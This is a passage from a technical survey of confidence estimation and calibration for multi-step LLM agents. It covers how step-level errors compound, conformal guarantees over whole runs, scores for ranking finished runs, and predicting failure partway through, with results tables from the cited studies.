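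Lin and colleagues use a coin toss to prove that calibrated confidence in each step does not determine the chance that the whole run succeeds. Suppose an agent takes two steps, and both succeed if a fair coin lands heads and fail if it lands tails. A score of 50% for each step is perfectly calibrated. Multiplying the scores gives 25%, but the true chance that both steps succeed is 50%. Now suppose the first step succeeds only on heads and the second only on tails. A score of 50% is still calibrated for each step and the product is still 25%, but the run can never succeed.

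For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂, and a correlation ρ between their outcomes,

P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose the first step succeeds 90% of the time. The second succeeds 95% of the time after a success and 45% of the time after a failure, which also comes to 90% overall. The correlation between the two steps is 0.5, so the chance that both succeed is 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 85.5%. For longer runs, the correlations between every pair of steps are not enough to determine the chance that every step succeeds.

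There is an exact rule for any number of steps:

P(all succeed) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1 succeeded) × P(step 3 | steps 1 and 2 succeeded) × …

In the example, this is 0.90 × 0.95, again 85.5%. The numbers to multiply are therefore each step's success rate in runs with no earlier failure, and these are hard to measure late in a run. If that rate is 95% at every step, about 77 of 1,000 runs will get through 50 steps without a failure.

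Lin and colleagues also measured how strongly steps depend on each other. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, an agent's steps were more likely to succeed when all its earlier steps had succeeded. Beyond the first few steps, multiplying the steps' overall success rates therefore underestimated the chance of an error-free run for both models tested. In chains of linked questions, steps were positively correlated in only one of four conditions, and that correlation was barely distinguishable from zero.

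The ALFWorld result suggests that multiplying accurate per-step success rates underestimates how reliable agents are. But an agent's stated confidence is often too high at each step, which pushes the product up. A product that looks about right may therefore result from these two errors cancelling out.

### When agents recover from a failed step

These calculations treat one failed step as the end of the run, but many agents can retry a call or change their plan. If an agent with a 99% success rate per step repairs half of its failures, its chance of completing 100 independent steps rises from 37% to 61%. If it repairs nine in ten, the chance is 90%.

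Real agents recover from some failures. *The Cost of Failure* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026) compared runs with and without a failed action, meaning one that was malformed or that the environment rejected. In ALFWorld, GPT-5.1 completed 33% of the runs with at least one failed action and 81% of the runs with none. For Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 43% and 60%. An agent can still fall short of completing the task without a failed action, because a valid action can be wrong, such as picking up the wrong object.

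One way to allow for recovery is to count a step as successful if the agent can still complete the task afterwards. The exact rule then gives the success rate of the whole run. But nobody can observe this kind of success while the agent is working, and estimating it means predicting the outcome of the run.

### Errors that stay in the context

Suppose the flight agent misreads 12 July as 12 June early in the run. It then searches for June flights, chooses the cheapest and fills in the form correctly. Each later step is a sensible response to the log, so each may get a high step score. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Zhang, Choubey and colleagues, 2026) describes an early error as becoming part of the "ground truth" for the next step.

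Even an error that changes nothing in the environment can affect an agent's later steps. Wang and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B completed 40.1% of ALFWorld tasks when its log contained no failed actions, but 6.7% when failed actions and their error messages made up at least 40% of the log. Harder tasks cause more failed actions, which could explain much of this gap.

To separate the two, they paused runs partway through and added failed actions with their error messages to the log, leaving the simulated room and the number of remaining actions unchanged. For comparison, they added neutral turns of the same length. The table gives the change in success rate in percentage points.

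| Turns added | Failed, a quarter of the way in | Neutral, a quarter of the way in | Failed, halfway | Neutral, halfway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.7 | −0.9 | −4.3 | −2.3 |
| 2 | −5.7 | −3.8 | −6.0 | −3.0 |
| 3 | −8.2 | −5.6 | −8.8 | −5.9 |

The failed turns lowered scores by 1.9 to 3.8 points more than the neutral ones did, so the record of failure did some harm of its own. The effect is modest, but the environment had openly rejected these errors. A misread date produces no error message, and this experiment doesn't show how much damage such silent errors do.

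Removing old failures from the log can help. Deleting one real failed turn raised success by 2 to 2.5 points, although this also shortened the log. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models could keep going longer when they saw only their most recent turns. That works only if the agent doesn't need older information, and a flight-booking agent often does. Prompting models to check their own work did not fully solve the problem.

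### Doubt lost in hand-offs

Agents pass results from one step to the next as text, search queries or tool calls. Suppose a model gives a 51% probability to searching for flights from Heathrow and 49% to Gatwick. It sends the same search as it would if it were 99% sure of Heathrow. The next component, which may be a different model, receives no information about how uncertain that choice was.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, argue that doubtful decisions look reliable when one component passes them to another, because a complete tool call or a neatly filled form seems to have passed some kind of check. The receiving component can still assess the result, but it doesn't receive the alternatives that the first component nearly chose.

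The simplest remedy is to send a confidence score along with the result. In tests by Shi and colleagues, every model was less overconfident when it received a signal of the sender's uncertainty. But one number doesn't show whether the next component should ask the customer or search again. Zhang and colleagues therefore keep the stated confidence and a written reason for it in the agent's log.

Shi and colleagues propose also passing on information from the model's activations. In a test on HotpotQA with a small Qwen model, activations preserved more of the model's uncertainty than the answer alone, a score or a written explanation. However, the test's labels were based on how much the model's sampled answers varied, so it measured whether uncertainty survived the hand-off, not whether the system made fewer mistakes. The method also requires access to the activations and models that can use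 them, which rules out most systems built on closed models.

### What tools do to confidence

Tools introduce errors that do not come from the model's knowledge. If the airline's database lists a cancelled flight as available, the agent may read the entry correctly and recommend the flight with high confidence. Sampling the recommendation ten times would not reveal the error, because all ten samples would rely on the same false entry.

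The formula of Oh and colleagues has a term for uncertain observations, but that term is hard to calculate. The agent's own model could estimate how predictable each message from a user or tool is. When Oh and colleagues tried this with users simulated by a language model, the agent's model gave the users' messages very different probabilities from those given by the model that wrote them. Real people and databases would probably be even harder to model.

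Search results can also make an agent more confident in answers that are still wrong. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-3B without tools, with a prompt to use a tool, and after reinforcement learning to use it. The table gives the results in that order. They averaged confidence only over questions that all three versions got wrong, to make the confidence figures comparable.

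| Tool and questions | Accuracy | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search, Natural Questions | 15.5% → 34.3% → 43.1% | 0.88 → 0.90 → 0.95 |
| Search, HotpotQA | 18.7% → 22.4% → 27.4% | 0.86 → 0.91 → 0.97 |
| Running code, MATH-500 | 63.4% → 48.6% → 77.0% | 0.97 → 0.91 → 0.89 |
| Running code, AIME 2024 | 12.2% → 4.4% → 18.2% | 0.97 → 0.92 → 0.87 |

The model became more confident in its wrong answers when it used search, and less confident in them when it ran code. Xuan and colleagues suggest that search returns noisy text that a model can easily mistake for support, while running code gives definite feedback.

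On HotpotQA, confidence in wrong answers rose by 11 points and accuracy by only 9. On Natural Questions, accuracy rose by 28 points and confidence had little room to rise, so overall overconfidence probably fell. But a fixed confidence threshold would still catch fewer of the remaining errors. These results come from one small model, and a larger one may judge search results better.

Training can reduce the problem. Xuan and colleagues trained search agents with a reward similar to RLCR's, but one that always scores a right answer above a wrong one, whatever the stated confidence. ECE fell by up to 68% and AUROC rose by up to 17% in relative terms.

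### Why guarantees for steps do not cover the run

Conformal guarantees for separate steps don't give a useful guarantee for the whole run. If each of ten steps has an error rate of at most 5%, the chance of at least one error could be as high as 50%.

The standard remedy is to divide the permitted error rate by the number of steps. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Li, 2026) gives the example of three steps and a 10% limit for the run, which leaves 3.3% per step. The stricter limit makes the prediction sets larger, so the agent passes more cases to a person. With 100 steps, the limit would be 0.1% per step, and setting a threshold that strict requires at least 999 labelled cases.

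In principle, a developer can get a tighter bound on a run's error rate by measuring how often errors at different steps occur together. Li tried this on a two-step system that classifies network traffic and then identifies the type of attack. Errors at the two steps had an average correlation of 0.30, mainly because some inputs were hard at both. With enough cases labelled at both steps, the bound was 13.7% tighter than with simple division. When Li combined only the separate guarantees and a limit on their overlap, it was 0.6% tighter.

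The guarantees for the separate steps may not hold either. They require new steps to be exchangeable with the labelled ones, but an agent's earlier actions determine what it sees later. If a coding agent opens the wrong file at step 3, its next steps take place in a situation that a correct run would never have reached, and a threshold set on steps from mostly correct runs may fail there. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) raises the same concern, and Xie considers exchangeability hard to justify wherever a system uses tools or holds a conversation.

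A change in context can break a guarantee even when the questions stay the same. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, Hu and Su (2026) set thresholds using models that answered alone, so that the prediction sets contained the right answer 90% of the time. That rate fell to 74% when the prompt also included the same wrong answer from several other models.

### Calibrating on whole runs

A guarantee for the whole run is possible if each complete run counts as one labelled case. The steps within a run can then depend on each other in any way, as long as the runs are exchangeable.

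Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, applied this idea to robots that follow spoken or written instructions. For example, a robot told to put "the bowl" in the microwave may see a plastic bowl and a metal one. At each step, a language model proposes several next actions and gives each a probability. The robot keeps the actions with probabilities above a threshold, acts if only one remains and otherwise asks a person to choose.

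To set the threshold, they record the probability of the correct action at every step of each labelled task and keep the lowest as the task's score. If the correct actions in a three-step task have probabilities of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.6, its score is 0.3. With 99 labelled tasks and a target of 90%, the threshold is the 90th-highest score. A new task then has at least a 90% chance that the correct action is among the remaining options at every step. If the person always chooses correctly, the robot completes at least 90% of tasks.

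The labelled tasks all assume that the earlier steps were correct. This assumption suits this system, because the person keeps the robot on the right path. An agent that works alone will sometimes continue from its own mistakes, so a developer has to calibrate on runs that include such mistakes.

Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, do this for agents that search and use tools. They give each step a risk score between 0 and 1, based for instance on whether a retrieved passage supports the answer, and combine the scores into one for the run:

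run risk = 1 − (1 − risk of step 1) × (1 − risk of step 2) × …

Steps with risks of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.02 give a run risk of 1 − (0.95 × 0.90 × 0.98) ≈ 0.16. The same multiplication fails as an estimate of the chance of success, but here it only has to rank runs, because the threshold is set from labelled runs using the same rule as conformal abstention. As with that method, the error rate among accepted runs can be higher than the target.

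Opoku and Banahene count a run as failed if any important step went wrong, even when the final answer looks fine. Suppose the system accepts a visibly wrong answer in 3% of runs and a plausible answer based on a faulty tool result in another 4%. The true failure rate is then 7%, but checking only final answers would give 3%.

Calibrating on whole runs needs much more data than calibrating on steps. Two hundred runs of 50 steps contain 10,000 steps but count as only 200 cases. The guarantee still holds only on average. The developer also has to collect and label complete runs again whenever the agent's tools or users change.

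## Scoring an agent run after it has finished

Calibrating on whole runs requires a score for each run, with likely successes scoring higher than likely failures. This score is easiest to compute after the agent has stopped, when the complete transcript is available. That is too late to prevent the agent's actions, but a developer can still use the score to decide whether a person should check a booking before the customer relies on it, or whether a code change should go live. Many of these scores are adapted from scores for single answers.

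### Turning answer scores into run scores

Token probabilities give a separate score for each step, so the developer has to choose which tokens to count and how to combine the steps. Agents often write some reasoning before they act, but *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) scored only the action, meaning the tool call or the message to the user.

Suppose a flight agent's four actions have length-normalised probabilities of .99 (asking for the customer's ID), .70 (searching for flights), .95 (booking) and .98 (confirming). The run's score could be that of its first step (.99), that of its last step (.98), the mean (.905) or the minimum (.70). When a run has many steps, a single doubtful one barely changes the mean. The minimum depends entirely on the most doubtful step, which may be harmless, and it tends to fall as runs get longer. None of these scores is the probability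 that the run succeeded, for the reasons given in the previous section.

Self-assessment takes one extra call, in which the model reads the transcript and either states its confidence or answers a P(True) question about whether the task succeeded. Bouchard and Chauhan ended the transcript at the agent's last action so the customer's reply could not reveal the outcome.

A consistency score requires running the whole task several times. Comparing the closing messages is simplest, but an agent can write "Your flight is booked" without having booked anything. Comparing the actions avoids this problem. One such score divides the number of action types that appear in both runs by the number that appear in either. If one run looked up the customer, searched for flights and booked, and another looked up the customer, searched for flights and transferred the call, the score is 2/4, or 0.5. But this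 score ignores the details of each action, so two runs with the same action types agree completely even if they book different dates.

Bouchard and Chauhan therefore also had a separate model, Gemini Flash-Lite, read pairs of transcripts and judge whether they led to the same outcome. Semantic entropy uses a similar test to decide whether two answers mean the same thing. They could check 1,365 of the model's judgments against the state of the database. When the model called two runs equivalent, it was right 88% of the time, and it recognised 93% of the equivalent pairs.

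Each of these comparisons requires a copy of the environment, because running an agent four times on a live system could book the same flight four times.

### How well the adapted scores work

Bouchard and Chauhan tested GPT-4o mini, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-9B and MiniMax-M3. They used 200 tasks from BFCL-v4 that require a series of tool calls. They also used 114 retail, 50 airline and 114 telecom tasks from τ²-bench, in which the agent serves a simulated customer under a company's rules. Each model did every task once at temperature 0 to produce the run to be scored, then three more times at temperature 0.7 for comparison.

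The table shows each family's mean AUROC over the 20 combinations of model and dataset, using the family's best-performing score for each combination.

| Family | Scores in the family | Extra runs | Mean AUROC | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 12 | 0 | 0.628 | 0.725 |
| Self-assessment | 2 | 0 | 0.691 | 0.885 |
| Agreement of closing messages | 1 | 3 | 0.603 | 0.832 |
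| Agreement of actions | 4 | 3 | 0.705 | 0.849 |
| Agreement of outcomes | 1 | 3 | 0.686 | 0.868 |

These averages overstate the performance of families with more scores, because the best score was chosen after the results were known, while a developer has to choose beforehand. P(True) alone averages about 0.64, and the overlap in action types about 0.66. The outcome comparison is the only score in its family, so its 0.686 needs no such correction and is higher than both.

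Token probabilities gave the least predictable results. For Qwen3.5-9B on telecom tasks, averaging the sequence probability over all steps gave an AUROC of 0.725, but using only the first step gave 0.228. Of the 240 token-probability results, 91 were worse than guessing, though many of these could be due to chance, since only 21 had a 95% interval entirely below 0.5. Reversing the score would not fix this, because the same score can be better than guessing on some tasks and worse on others. With GPT-4o mini, for example, the lowest length-normalised probability in the run had an AUROC of 0.72 on retail tasks and 0.24 on telecom tasks.

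One plausible reason for the reversals is that a stuck agent repeats itself, and repeated text is easy for a model to predict. *From Sequence to Structure* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found that the riskiest step in a failed run was usually very similar to earlier ones. It also found that in Qwen3.5-27B's airline runs, sequence probability was usually higher for failed runs than for successful ones (AUROC 0.205).

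The number of turns was a surprisingly strong baseline. On the three τ²-bench datasets, ranking shorter runs above longer ones gave a mean AUROC of about 0.66. The best token-probability score for each combination, again chosen afterwards, averaged 0.62, and P(True) averaged about 0.59. Comparing outcomes took three extra runs and reached 0.68, only slightly better than counting turns. Run length can also mislead, as it did for GPT-4o mini on telecom, where its AUROC was 0.40, below chance. But like answer length for single answers, it needs no extra computation and belongs in every test.

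Agreement between runs has the same weakness as agreement between answers, because an agent can fail the same way every time. On τ²-bench, the judge found the same outcome in 95% of pairs where both runs succeeded, 22% where only one did, and 40% where both failed. GPT-4o mini completed only 11% of telecom tasks, so most pairs there were two failed runs, and the AUROC of the outcome comparison fell to 0.34.

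More reruns would probably help. On τ²-bench, comparing outcomes across runs gave a mean AUROC of 0.63 with one extra run and 0.68 with three, and several scores were still improving. An alternative that takes less compute is to keep the original transcript and resample only the next action at each step. On airline tasks with GPT-4o mini, this reached an AUROC of at most 0.588, while comparing the outcomes of whole runs reached 0.647. With 50 tasks and 12 successes, that difference could easily be due to chance.

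Most of the rankings in this study are similarly uncertain. The 95% intervals typically extend about 0.10 on either side of the estimate, and about 0.17 for the eight combinations with fewer than 20 successes or fewer than 20 failures. On airline tasks, the best consistency score beat the best self-assessment for all five models, but only the gap for Qwen3.5-9B was clearly larger than zero.

In an earlier pilot, Oh and colleagues averaged each score over the run and measured how well it predicted success on τ²-bench. They used larger models but got no better results.

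| Model and tasks | Success rate | Token log-probability | Token entropy | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, retail | 50.9% | 0.597 | 0.580 | 0.575 |
| GPT-4.1, telecom | 51.7% | 0.624 | 0.611 | 0.685 |
| Kimi-K2.5, retail | 44.7% | 0.469 | 0.468 | 0.523 |
| Kimi-K2.5, telecom | 96.5% | 0.645 | 0.664 | 0.580 |

The last row depends on very few failures. Oh and colleagues also tracked average uncertainty through the run and found that, on telecom tasks, it fell more sharply towards the end of failed runs than of successful ones. An agent may therefore be failing even as its uncertainty falls.

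Bouchard and Chauhan had the agents write tool calls as ordinary text so that they could read the probabilities, which the built-in tool-calling interfaces that many companies use often don't provide. The consistency scores don't require these probabilities. When GPT-4o mini repeated the retail tasks with built-in tool calling, the outcome comparison had an AUROC of 0.761, compared with 0.759 for text.

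### Weighting steps and tracing doubt between them

A simple average treats every step as equally important and ignores the connections between them. Several methods try to correct this.

Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SAUP*, give more weight to steps at which the agent seems to have strayed from the task. With U as a step's uncertainty, W as its weight and N as the number of steps,

run uncertainty = √( (1/N) × Σ (Wᵢ × Uᵢ)² )

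Squaring makes the most uncertain steps count for more. If three steps have uncertainties of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7, the ordinary mean is 0.30. This formula gives 0.41 with equal weights, and 0.81 if the last step has a weight of 2.

To set the weights, SAUP measures how far the run so far has moved from the original question, and how poorly each action matches what the environment returned. A hidden Markov model, which infers an unseen state from a series of measurements, then estimates whether the agent is on track, moderately off or far off. Zhao and colleagues trained it on steps they had labelled by hand. They tested SAUP on agents that answered questions using Wikipedia or Google. The table shows AUROCs averaged over two Llama 3 models and GPT-4o.

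| Questions | Mean of steps | Formula with equal weights | SAUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.717 | 0.742 | 0.768 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 0.609 | 0.617 | 0.644 |
| StrategyQA (yes/no, several facts needed) | 0.633 | 0.645 | 0.793 |

The learned weights added 15 points on StrategyQA but less than 3 on the other two sets.

Bouchard and Chauhan tried several scores modelled on SAUP, and the best averaged 0.434 on τ²-bench, worse than guessing. The best simple rule, which used the last step's sequence probability, averaged 0.53. They don't treat this as a test of SAUP, because their transcripts had no hand-labelled steps or separate record of the agent's reasoning. The version with equal weights scored 0.426, so the token probabilities probably caused more of the problem than the weights did.

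*UProp* (Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2025) divides the uncertainty of each step into two parts. The first is the model's uncertainty about the step given everything that has happened so far. The second is how much the step depends on earlier choices that could have gone differently. If the flight agent was unsure whether to choose Heathrow or Gatwick, its choice of a Heathrow flight is doubtful even if that flight is the obvious one among those listed.

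Measuring the second part exactly would mean exploring every alternative at every step, and the number of possible runs grows exponentially. UProp instead samples ten possible decisions at each step, picks one at random and continues from there until the run ends. It repeats this for ten runs. The more the other nine decisions at a step differ from the chosen one, the more uncertainty that step adds to later ones. UProp then corrects the score for the number of steps, since longer runs would otherwise always look more uncertain. A five-step task needs about 500 sampled decisions, compared with five for an ordinary run.

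Across five models, UProp had a mean AUROC of 0.771 on a set of Linux tasks, compared with 0.748 for averaging each step's entropy over the same samples. On StrategyQA, the figures were 0.628 and 0.593. Removing the inherited part lowered the AUROC on the Linux tasks by 4 to 7 points. This drop overstates the inherited part's value, because for four of the five models the reduced version was also worse than averaged entropy. The gain of about 2 points over averaged entropy is a fairer estimate, and it seems small for a method that needs so many samples.

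RUPA, the method by Ma and colleagues, needs only one run. It links each step to the earlier events it seems to depend on, such as a similar action, an error message or the user's latest instruction. The uncertainty passed on to a step is a weighted average over those linked events. Each weight depends on the type of link and shrinks by a fifth for every further step back. Suppose the agent is at step 6. Step 5 had an uncertainty of 0.2, and a link to the previous step has a strength of 0.35. A failed search at step 3 had an uncertainty of 0.8, and a link to an error has a strength of 0.85, which distance reduces to 0.54. Ignoring smaller adjustments, the average is

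(0.35 × 0.2 + 0.54 × 0.8) ÷ (0.35 + 0.54) ≈ 0.56

The old error therefore counts more than the recent, uneventful step. RUPA also raises the score when a step seems unrelated to the original goal. It combines the result with a running average of past uncertainty, then adds the step's own uncertainty.

Ma and colleagues compared RUPA with their own runs of SAUP and UProp. They used six open models on τ²-bench, Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and GAIA (research and planning tasks for a general assistant). The table gives the mean AUROC over the three benchmarks.

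| Model | Entropy | SAUP | UProp | RUPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.559 | 0.595 | 0.588 | 0.656 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.579 | 0.608 | 0.595 | 0.645 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.711 | 0.761 | 0.721 | 0.780 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.806 | 0.842 | 0.836 | 0.861 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.492 | 0.520 | 0.567 | 0.577 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 0.666 | 0.670 | 0.669 | 0.718 |

SAUP and UProp each beat entropy by about 3 points on average, and RUPA beat it by about 7. A rival group tested SAUP and UProp and had less reason to tune them well, so the results may understate both methods. RUPA had the best average for every model but was not best on every benchmark. On τ²-bench with GPT-OSS-120B, it scored 0.577 and UProp scored 0.716. The choice of model mattered much more than the choice of method. Plain entropy worked better on Gemma 4 31B than RUPA did on any of the other five models.

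The links seem to help. With MiniMax-M2.7, replacing them with random ones lowered RUPA's AUROC from 0.718 to 0.681, about as much as removing them did.

### Learning from labelled runs

SAUP needs labels for individual steps, but it is usually much easier to record whether each run succeeded. Holistic Trajectory Calibration, a method from *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026), uses such records to train a simple model.

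The method computes 48 numbers from the token probabilities of a run. They describe how confidence changes from step to step, how much it varies within a step, what it looks like in the first and last steps, and how long the run is. A logistic regression then weights these numbers and converts them to a probability of success. One version of the training pushes the weights of unhelpful numbers to zero. The model is simple enough to learn from a few hundred runs. In tests with 100 to 400 labelled runs, its errors were lower and more stable than those of neural networks that take the probabilities directly as input.

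The table compares the smaller version with the average token probability over the whole run, after temperature scaling, which adjusts a score's calibration with a single fitted number. GPQA contains graduate-level science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam contains very hard questions from many fields.

| Questions | AUROC, average | AUROC, trained | ECE, average | ECE, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
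| SimpleQA | 0.691 | 0.752 | 0.077 | 0.068 |
| GPQA | 0.643 | 0.706 | 0.136 | 0.102 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.570 | 0.644 | 0.433 | 0.031 |

The ranking improved by 6 to 7 points on all three. But on Humanity's Last Exam, the last step's token probability alone gave 0.628, so the extra features added less there than they appear to in the table.

Features of the first and last steps were most often the strongest predictors, but the useful features changed with the task, which limits how well a trained model transfers. A model trained on SimpleQA worked as well on HotpotQA as one trained on HotpotQA itself, but on GPQA its AUROC was 0.629, compared with 0.706 for a model trained on GPQA. A model trained on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, ranked runs on Humanity's Last Exam as well as one trained on that exam but was badly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.504 instead of 0.031. Anyone who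 uses such a model on new tasks should at least recalibrate it on labelled runs from those tasks.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a general version on seven datasets and tested it on GAIA, which was not one of them. It had the lowest ECE, 0.118, compared with 0.142 for a model trained on GAIA. Its AUROC was 0.647, below the GAIA-trained model's 0.686 but above the 0.607 for the last step's token probability.

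## Predicting an agent's failure before it finishes

By the time an agent finishes a run, it has spent the money and may already have booked the wrong flight. A warning halfway through could save the remaining cost, or all of it if the warning came before the start. But a confidence score would then have to predict how the whole run will end from only part of it. In most tests so far, an agent's confidence partway through a run predicted the outcome only slightly better than guessing, with command-line tasks the main exception.

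### Asking before, during and after the work

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked three models to estimate their chances at different stages of the same 100 programming tasks. The tasks came from SWE-bench Pro, in which an agent changes the code of a large software project and tests decide whether the change works. An average solution alters 107 lines across four files. GPT-5.2-Codex solved 35% of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 27% and Gemini 3 Pro solved 22%. (Newer models have since overtaken all three.)

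A separate agent built on the same model made each estimate. It could read and search the project's files but couldn't run code. Before the work began, it saw only the task and the project. During the work, it read the transcript up to a certain point. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished change, called a patch. In a variant of the review, the agent was prompted to look for bugs before estimating. Each cell in the table gives the average estimate, then the AUROC.

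| When | GPT (35% solved) | Claude (27% solved) | Gemini (22% solved) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 70%, 0.62 | 64%, 0.64 | 99%, 0.53 |
| A quarter of the way | 67%, 0.53 | 58%, 0.62 | 87%, 0.49 |
| Halfway | 63%, 0.51 | 37%, 0.52 | 80%, 0.64 |
| Three quarters | 47%, 0.53 | 17%, 0.52 | 67%, 0.64 |
| After | 73%, 0.58 | 61%, 0.55 | 77%, 0.51 |
| After, looking for bugs | 61%, 0.55 | 47%, 0.64 | 62%, 0.57 |

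Nearly every average prediction is far above the model's actual success rate. After reviewing its patches, Gemini predicted 77% success on average, but 22% of them worked. Its predictions before starting work averaged 99%, so they could barely distinguish easy tasks from hard ones.

For all three models, estimates made before the work had a higher AUROC than estimates made after reviewing the patch, although the reviewer had more information. The advantage is tentative because, with only 100 tasks, the 95% interval for GPT runs from 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and from 0.46 to 0.70 after it. If the advantage is real, one explanation is that a plausible patch raises the reviewer's estimate even when the patch is wrong. When asked to add a dark-mode option to a web browser, one agent first estimated a 45% chance of success because it would have to know the exact name of a setting in the underlying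 software. After reading a patch whose logic seemed sound, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

Confidence estimates made during the work tended to fall as the agent progressed, by about the same amount in successful and failed runs. Claude's fell slightly more in successful runs, by 46 points compared with 38. A system that stopped the agent whenever its confidence dropped would therefore stop many runs that were going to succeed. Gemini's estimates may have distinguished successful from failed runs from halfway onwards, with an AUROC of 0.64, but that figure is based on only 22 successes.

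Looking for bugs reduced ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude, and raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52. Some of this improvement doesn't require telling working patches from failing ones, because lowering every estimate by the same amount improves calibration when a model is overconfident. Kaddour and colleagues therefore compared how far the estimates fell for working and failing patches.

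The bug-hunting prompt lowered GPT's estimates by 11 points for working patches and 12 for failing ones, so it barely helped to tell them apart. Platt scaling of the ordinary reviews gave an ECE of 0.01, far better than the bug-hunting prompt did, but the AUROC was still only 0.58, so those well-calibrated estimates are not very useful either. Claude's estimates fell by 8 points for working patches and 16 for failing ones, and Gemini's by 5 and 18. These reviewers seem to have found some real bugs, though neither difference was statistically significant. In one case, an ordinary review gave a small change to a library catalogue's search code an 85% chance of being right. The bug-hunting review gave it 25%, after finding that another part of the code would leave the new field out of the results.

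Asking a different model to review the patches didn't solve the problem. In a smaller test on 25 tasks, GPT estimated an average 74% chance of success for its own patches and 51% for Gemini's, while Gemini estimated 72% for its own and 91% for GPT's. All four estimates were too high, and no AUROC exceeded 0.57.

### When agents change direction

In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had the working agent state its confidence at every step, instead of using a separate reviewer. They tested five open models with 27 billion to 1 trillion parameters, each equipped with a search engine and a tool for reading web pages. The questions came from BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are hard to find online, from its Chinese counterpart, and from Humanity's Last Exam. Each model attempted every question eight times, and runs averaged 14 to 32 steps, depending on the benchmark.

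Halfway through a run, stated confidence had an average AUROC of about 0.60, and every token-probability score did worse. At 90% of the run, every score, including stated confidence, was still below 0.70. At the last step, the AUROC of stated confidence rose to 0.85. Training a classifier to combine five scores did not improve early prediction.

Suppose a system flags every run in which the agent's confidence is below 90%. Halfway through, this catches 96% of the runs that will fail, but only 64% of the flagged runs fail, barely more than the 62% failure rate across all runs. At the last step, the same threshold catches 76% of the failures, and 88% of the flagged runs fail.

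Li and colleagues attribute the late jump to path switching, in which an agent abandons one line of search for another. In one run, the agent had to find a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It first searched for headmasters who became ambassadors, with 70% confidence, then tried the Nobel Prize clue, and finally combined the two. Its confidence was lowest, at 55%, on the combined search, which led to the right man. The earlier, higher scores were for searches the agent later dropped.

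They counted the switches by searching the transcripts for phrases such as "let me try a different approach". They found at least one switch in 87% of BrowseComp runs, with an average of 8.5 per run, and in 37% of runs on Humanity's Last Exam. The real numbers are probably higher, since this method missed about a quarter of the switches in a sample they checked by hand.

Confidence became much more informative after the last switch. Question difficulty could explain this if hard questions caused both more switching and worse predictions, so one model's BrowseComp questions were grouped by how many of its eight attempts at each had succeeded. Between the step before the last switch and the fifth step after it, AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.74 on hard questions, from 0.54 to 0.82 on medium ones and from 0.57 to 0.77 on easy ones.

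This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because steps after the last switch are also closer to the end of the run, where confidence is more informative anyway. Early prediction was also weak on Humanity's Last Exam, where most runs had no detected switch, so something else is probably involved too. In addition, nobody can know that a switch is the last one until the run is over.

Li and colleagues saw the same weak start and late jump when they tried two other prompts, with one model on two benchmarks. These prompts asked about the final answer, while the main prompt asked how likely the next step was to return useful information. The main prompt's wording was a possible cause of the pattern, because an agent can be right to expect a useful search result and still end up with the wrong answer.

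Command-line tasks gave earlier signals of failure. On the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2, the halfway AUROC was 0.66, 0.72 and 0.78 for the three models tested. Even a fifth of the way through, it was between 0.66 and 0.76. Li and colleagues suggest this is because commands have lasting effects. A command can overwrite a file the agent needs later, whereas a search leaves the web unchanged, so an agent that drops a bad idea loses only time. Agents also changed direction less often on these tasks, about twice per run. But some command-line tasks may look hard from the start, and that alone would raise an early AUROC computed over many tasks.

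Partway through a run, another model may predict an agent's failure better than the agent's own stated confidence. In one test, GLM-5.1 read unfinished BrowseComp runs by GLM-4.7 and looked for signs of trouble, such as repeated failed searches. Halfway through the runs, its predictions had an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.56 for the agent's confidence. By the end, the agent's confidence was the better predictor, at 0.93 compared with 0.81. This was a single test with one pair of models.

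### Overconfidence that grows during a run

If an agent states its chance of success at every step, those estimates can also be tested for calibration. Lin and colleagues propose the trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error (TC-ECE), which treats each step as a checkpoint. It pairs the confidence stated there with the outcome of the whole run, pools the pairs from all runs and computes the ordinary ECE. Individual steps don't need labels.

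The test used Qwen2.5-32B, which answered 300 HotpotQA questions in at most six steps each. The TC-ECE was 0.125, which seems tolerable, but the results look different when the steps are separated.

| Step | Runs that reached it | Stated chance of success | Actual success | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 0.49 | 0.66 | −0.17 |
| 2 | 299 | 0.63 | 0.66 | −0.03 |
| 3 | 256 | 0.84 | 0.68 | +0.16 |
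| 4 | 55 | 0.62 | 0.35 | +0.28 |
| 5 | 29 | 0.56 | 0.28 | +0.28 |
| 6 | 15 | 0.45 | 0.13 | +0.32 |

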